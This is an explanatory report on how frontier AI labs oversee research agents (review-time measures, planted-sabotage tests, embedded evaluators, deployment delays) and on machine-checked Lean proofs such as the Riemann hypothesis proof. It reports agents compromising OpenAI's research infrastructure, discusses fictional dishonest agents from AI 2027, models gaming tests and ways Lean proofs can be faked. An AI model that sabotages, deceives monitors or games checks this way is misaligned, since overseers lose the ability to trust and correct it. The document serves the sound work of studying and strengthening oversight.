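A study that Anthropic published in February 2026 gives some idea of how closely people supervise agents, though it covers users of its coding tool, Claude Code, in general and not Anthropic's own researchers. According to a summary that CFA UK reposted, new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they aren't simply rubber-stamping its work. They have stopped approving each step and instead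 watch for trouble, which is probably a better use of their attention.

People can interrupt an agent only when they notice trouble, and a wrong assumption may not cause any until much later. On the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. So the timing of human review depends largely on whether the agent detects that it needs help.

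In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic publicly measures oversight of its agents, along with AI's share of the research and how the company divides its computing power, and gives a first snapshot. For Google, Chan and colleagues cite a figure from its parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates half of new code. That figure doesn't measure how much of the code engineers read.

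The companies also use AI to watch their agents. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused one stage of training for its latest models intended for release. It also extended its monitoring, which evidently had not covered everything. OpenAI's September post does not explain how the company discovered the compromise or give the share of errors and misconduct that its monitors catch.

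### Whether AI can judge research

AI agents can already do some kinds of alignment research well when a score defines success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

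With goals like these, a supervisor can see whether a method works without following every experiment. People still have to decide which failures matter and how to measure them. A method could teach a model to behave well only in situations the tests cover, as with Agent-3's honesty training. The supervisor could guard against this by keeping some tests secret from the agents, which takes much less time than reading all their work.

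Agents still seem to struggle with research that has less clearly defined goals, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article from August 2026. Its authors call the result tentative and acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI. Researchers at OpenAI, who use newer systems every day, also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

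Judgement matters most when choosing which projects get people and computing power. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, scored below 50 per cent.

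The newer models had not necessarily become worse judges. Agreeing on 60 per cent of 92 pairs means getting 55 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 26. Baig, Joren and Benton reported the best of several models, which makes a lucky score more likely. If ten models had all been guessing, the best would have reached 55 about a third of the time. The human estimate of 77 per cent, or about 71 pairs, is far too high to be luck. There is fairly strong evidence that people can judge these pairs better than chance, even though they often disagree with each other, but only weak evidence that models can.

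A company could make up for weak judgement by taking a majority vote of many AI reviewers if they made their mistakes independently. With 25 such reviewers, each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 85 per cent of the time. But 25 copies of one model would mostly share the same preferences and mistakes. People with different backgrounds are more useful for such a vote, but the company has far fewer of them.

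AI's judgement may improve. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the November post said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. A system with good ideas may still fail to recognise bad ones, and someone still has to catch its errors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

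Errors can survive even in work with a definite right answer. On 6 October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, many with versions that a computer could check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. Anyone could check these papers for mistakes, but most of what the agents produce inside OpenAI never reaches outside readers. A similar error there would be found only by the company's own checks or when something stops working.

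### Measuring oversight inside a company

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, several of which concern oversight. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers are keeping up could start with these measures.

One proposed measure is how researchers spend their time. Software would track what is on researchers' screens, and an AI system would sort the activity into categories such as writing code, directing agents and reviewing their output. The company would report the average and median share of time for each category and follow changes over the months. OpenAI's November post already includes a section on how its researchers spend their time, so a company can evidently collect some data of this kind.

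Review hours have to be compared with the amount of work to review. The median researcher's use of AI quadrupled between August and October. If the amount to review grew just as fast, a researcher who went from one hour of review a day to two over those months would spend half as much time on each piece. A company that looked only at the hours might conclude that oversight had doubled.

Time on screen is also an imperfect measure of attention, as it was for the Utah judges. Chan and colleagues note that the software would not record how hard someone is concentrating or any thinking they do away from the computer. Researchers may also object to having their screens watched all day. The measure would be most useful for spotting extreme cases, such as a team that merges hundreds of changes a week and spends almost no time looking at them.

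Chan and colleagues propose assessing the quality of review more directly by checking past work. A company would take a random sample of pull requests, analyses of experiments and records of training runs. For each, it would record whether a person had reviewed it, how thoroughly, and how much AI had helped, along with any faults, how serious they were and when someone found them. A fault found six months later, after other experiments have relied on the result, is worse than the same fault found on the day of review.

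A simple comparison can be misleading, though, if people read the riskier changes. Suppose they read 200 risky changes and let 1,000 routine ones through unread, and 8 of the risky changes and 10 of the routine ones later turn out to be faulty. That is 4 per cent of the changes people read and 1 per cent of those they didn't, which makes review look harmful. But 40 of the risky changes might have been faulty before anyone read them. To measure the effect of review, the company has to compare changes of similar risk, and ideally choose at random which of them people read.

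Chan and colleagues expect these retrospective checks to take more effort than the other oversight measures they recommend to companies. People disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific analysis, and much work is done partly by humans and partly by AI. The checks also find only faults that somebody eventually notices. If tests and reviewers catch human mistakes well but AI mistakes poorly, the AI work will look better than it is.

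For this last problem, a company could use another of their proposals and instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment, hide a weakness in some code or manipulate a test result. It could then count how often its reviewers and monitors notice, a figure missing from OpenAI's September post. This resembles the planted cancers in the radiology experiment. The company would have to run the exercise on a copy of its systems to avoid real damage, and it would not learn how often its AI attempts sabotage without instructions.

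The simplest useful step may be to list what AI systems are allowed to do without a person's approval. Chan and colleagues suggest keeping such a list and updating it regularly. It would not show whether anyone reads the work that does require approval, but it would distinguish a company that has openly dropped human review for some changes from one that still requires people to sign off on changes they have no time to review.

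### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies may not want to publish measures that make them look careless, and outsiders cannot easily check the ones they do publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore agreed to let evaluators from other organisations work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

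Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 cited a survey of Anthropic staff as part of its evidence that the danger from automated research was low. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, among other problems. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

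Over eleven weeks from August, METR then studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Unlike Boeing's delegates, METR took no payment from the company it was checking. But it used Anthropic's AI for free, mostly to analyse data, so even these outside reviewers relied partly on the company's AI.

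The team read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and found it less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private report's indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

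Rounding down mattered because Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the earlier rate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's later findings as showing that the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

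The evaluators' access was valuable because a public reader could not have discovered the difference between the two versions. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and reveal where they depended on redacted evidence. This is better than silence, but outsiders have to trust METR because they cannot fully check its work.

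Evaluators also have little time compared with the agents. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks put in about 137 workdays. At OpenAI's October rate, one average researcher's agents run for that long in 24 days. Embedded evaluators can sample code and question staff, but they cannot replace a company's own reviewers. They could do more by checking how well those reviewers work, for instance by choosing the changes for a retrospective check themselves, without telling the company in advance.

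### Waiting before using a new model

Delaying the use of new models could also help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A wait lets staff test a model before colleagues depend on it and before its ideas and code go into the next one. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Agent-4 is doing most of OpenBrain's research by the time people gather evidence against it, so stopping it would slow the company's work.

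A fourteen-day wait contains ten working days. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, although it was a different kind of investigation. Tests that Anthropic has prepared in advance may finish in time, but signs of trouble that appear only after weeks of real research would come too late. Like a minimum review time for warrants, the wait can pass without anyone looking closely. It would be more effective if a named person had to report the test results and could extend the wait.

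The rest of the research can also continue in the meantime. On 7 August OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run its Astra model, because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, one group of training experiments used 59.2 per cent less computing power for Astra, but researchers made up for about 85 per cent of that reduction by using more for other models. If Anthropic's researchers likewise continue with older models during the 14 days, the company will lose little research time, but people will have just as much output to review.

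Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies each agree not to build models beyond a certain level until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. The level would depend partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but warns that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and behave honestly. Two models with the same loss could therefore need very different amounts of supervision.

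The companies would also have to agree on what counts as good enough monitoring. They could easily report the number of monitors or the hours people spend on review, but a company could raise both without catching more errors. The share of planted sabotage that a company catches would be harder to inflate, provided that outside evaluators designed the sabotage and the company's reviewers did not know when to expect it.

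## A 17-million-line proof accepted on a computer's check

People sometimes have good reason to accept work that nobody has read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge published a four-page note with the proof but no paper. The next day, Lean's community certified the proof as correct.

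### How a proof checker works

A proof checker tests whether each step of a formally written proof follows from what came before, using a fixed set of rules. Here is a complete proof in Lean:

```
theorem chain (a b c : Nat) (h1 : a = b) (h2 : b = c) : a = c := by
  rw [h1]
  rw [h2]
```

The first line states that, for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, if *a* equals *b* (h1) and *b* equals *c* (h2), then *a* equals *c*. The second line uses h1 to rewrite *a* as *b*, which leaves *b* = *c* to prove. The third uses h2 to rewrite *b* as *c*. That leaves *c* = *c*, which Lean accepts because everything equals itself. Without the third line, Lean would report that *b* = *c* was still unproved.

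Lean translates commands like these into much smaller steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that applies only the basic rules. The kernel will reject any step that breaks a rule, whether the mistake came from the proof or from another part of Lean.

The kernel applies the same rules to the ten-millionth step as to the first, so its checking does not get worse when errors are rare, as a radiologist's does. The proof would also be just as valid if a dishonest system, such as Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, had written it.

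Until recently, people had to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, has about 500,000 lines and took 20 work-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). This year Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

### What people still have to read

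A checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to make sure it is the statement they wanted. They need to read the statement and the definitions of its terms, and check which assumptions the proof makes. They also need some reason to trust the checking program.

A wrong definition can make a valid proof worthless. Sample code on Lean's website defines a prime as a number greater than 1 that is not divisible by any smaller number above 1, then proves that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor. If the definition left out the requirement that a prime be greater than 1, the number 1 would count as prime, and the proof would need only one step, because 1 divides everything. Lean would accept that proof, although it would establish nothing about actual primes.

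In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested Lean on seven tiny files, most of them deceptive. Five appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one called 1 prime. All seven compiled without errors. Three of the tricks changed the meaning of a term and passed every automated check, so only someone who read the definitions could catch them. Listing the proof's assumptions exposed two more, and running the proof through the kernel again exposed another.

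The dangerous mistakes in a statement are those that make it easier to prove. Some others are harmless because they make it impossible to prove. For example, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so no proof of it would compile.

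### How the community checked the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short and people had written it long before the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which has more than 700 contributors. The person who added it, in a change titled *relate to Dirichlet series*, wrote that they did it "just for fun". *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described the statement more than a year before Alpöge's announcement.

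The statement is that the zeta function, which encodes information about the primes, equals zero only at inputs whose real part is exactly one half, apart from the well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also excludes the input 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to give it a value.

In Alpöge's code, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 contain the proof, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they wrote their own file for the statement, importing only Mathlib, rather than relying on those two. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

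The proof's assumptions were also easy to inspect. An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry". *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that Lean accepts this in place of a proof of any statement. An author could also add the desired conclusion as an assumption. Either would appear in the list of assumptions that Lean prints on request. For the Riemann proof, that list contains only Lean's three standard assumptions, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

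The checking program was harder to trust because Lean's kernel had contained a serious bug only four months earlier. In July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that worked only because of the bug. Three days later someone reduced it to a short proof of a false statement, and Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour of that report, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

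Lean's users therefore recommend running a proof through several checkers by different authors, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in all of them. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that the checker had only just been finished when the community needed it. Breitner had never seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but thought the risk worth removing.

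Sutherland's copy of con-leche accepted the entire Riemann proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on the day of the release. Another checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it could not process one feature of the proof. A third checker ran out of its allotted steps on five files until Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche and nanoda read a copy of the proof that contained only data, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

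Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the same result from separate checks at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein each ran their checks with the help of Claude Code, from the company whose AI had found the proof. Others don't have to take their word for the results, because both published what anyone would need to repeat the checks, and dozens of people compiled the code themselves.

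Some researchers still expect a bad proof to get through. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* offers a bet that within a year an AI-written proof of a significant result will survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before someone finds that its statement is subtly wrong or that it relies on a bug in Lean. The community certified the Riemann proof in only about a day, but used a statement that experts had already vetted and checkers that come with their own proofs, so both flaws were unlikely.

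### How long a person would need

Earlier estimates in this comparison assumed that a person reads 120,000 words in an eight-hour day. At about ten words or symbols per line of Lean, that is 12,000 lines a day. Following the mathematics would take far longer, so a more realistic pace is one line a minute, or 480 a day. The table assumes 250 working days a year. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same theorems in two editions.

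| Version | Lines | At newspaper speed | At one line a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 5.7 years | 142 years |
| Shortened, readable edition | 300,000 | 25 days | 2.5 years |
| Shortened, compact edition | 76,000 | 6 days | 158 days |

The edition meant for readers is four times as long as the compact edition, so the compact one may not be the easiest to follow. Rubinstein's team checked the compact edition within a day. Six kernels accepted it, and the final run took five hours.

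A determined mathematician could now read a complete proof, but would be more likely than the six kernels to miss a faulty step. Reading the proof would therefore add little confidence that it is correct.

### When the statement is too long to read

Other theorems require people to read far more. The AI company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to the Xena blog, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, mostly in a library that AI wrote. Reading them at one line a minute would take nearly 12 working days. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most complicated definitions.

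Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right. That is reasonable here, because a mistake in one of the groups on the list would probably make the theorem false. But the same reasoning would not work for a theorem that a mistake could make trivial, like the one about prime factors.

Someone still has to read the formal statement, even when it is short. OpenAI's October release contained 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of its theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would still accept an unchecked result. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error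 had no Lean code.

### Proofs about software

Programmers can also use proof checkers to show that code has certain properties. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had done this for 123 open-source libraries, pieces of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel which took experts 20 person-years to verify. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Reading them at newspaper speed would take one person 60 years.

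The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of inputs to see which ones make them crash. Such testing can cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. A program that accepts ten bytes has about 10²⁴ of them, and trying a million a second would take 38 billion years. A proof can cover them all, for instance by showing that the program always checks the length of its input before reading it.

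According to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), existing tests were turned into formal statements, and Claude proved that the test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input of up to 64 megabytes. Exploiting memory errors is one of the most common ways to take over a computer. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of testing had missed, and the fixes are useful even to people who never look at the proofs.

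But the guarantee covers only single-threaded test programs compiled for RISC-V chips, which most laptops and phones don't use. It also doesn't cover programs that call the library in ways the tests don't.

Most importantly, a program can run without crashing and still do the wrong thing. A payment system that sends every transfer twice may have no memory errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines such logic bugs as conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Someone has to write those rules down before logic bugs can be ruled out. For one compression program in Linux, a published standard already describes what the program should do, so Claude was able to go further and prove that the program follows the standard.

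A proof that a program is correct also doesn't cover the software the program depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random inputs to a verified compression program exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that Lean programs need in order to run.

### Research that no proof checker can judge

OpenBrain could use such proofs for some of its code, including the software that isolates its AI systems, and its staff would have less to read. They would still have to judge most of the research themselves, because a proof checker can only test exact statements.

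Suppose a company wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest. It asks the model 1,000 questions before and after the training and compares the average scores. A proof could establish that the program calculates those averages correctly, but someone would still have to investigate empirically whether the questions resemble situations in which a lie would matter, and whether anything else about the model changed in the meantime.

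Research priorities are even further from what a computer can prove. Choosing between two projects depends on what the company values and what it expects each to discover. AI models have so far been little better than chance at judging safety proposals.

Formalising the claim that a model is honest runs into the same problem as defining a prime. A company could define an honest model as one that gives the right answers on a test. A model that lies only outside the test would satisfy this definition, so a valid proof would give false reassurance, as rising test scores can. A better definition would compare the model's answers with what it believes, but nobody has yet defined a model's beliefs precisely enough for a proof checker.

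### Correctness and understanding

Even mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that companies will produce true statements faster than anyone can absorb them, and that people will lose the habit of passing ideas to one another.

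Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups was already thousands of pages long, more than any one mathematician could fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI produces, as they have with difficult human work.

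Mathematicians have begun to explain the Riemann proof in ordinary mathematical language. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 parts and links them to the code. Rubinstein, with help from three companies' AI systems, wrote a guide that had reached 265 pages two days after the announcement. The guide still relies on 13 intermediate claims that it does not prove, so mathematicians were certain of the result well before they had a complete explanation.

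Knowing that a proof is correct is enough for some purposes. Many published theorems begin by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now use them without that condition. But someone who wants to apply the proof's method to a different problem has to know why it works. Similarly, a programmer can use any of the 123 libraries without reading its proof, but anyone who wants to change one has to understand the code, and the changed version will need a new proof.
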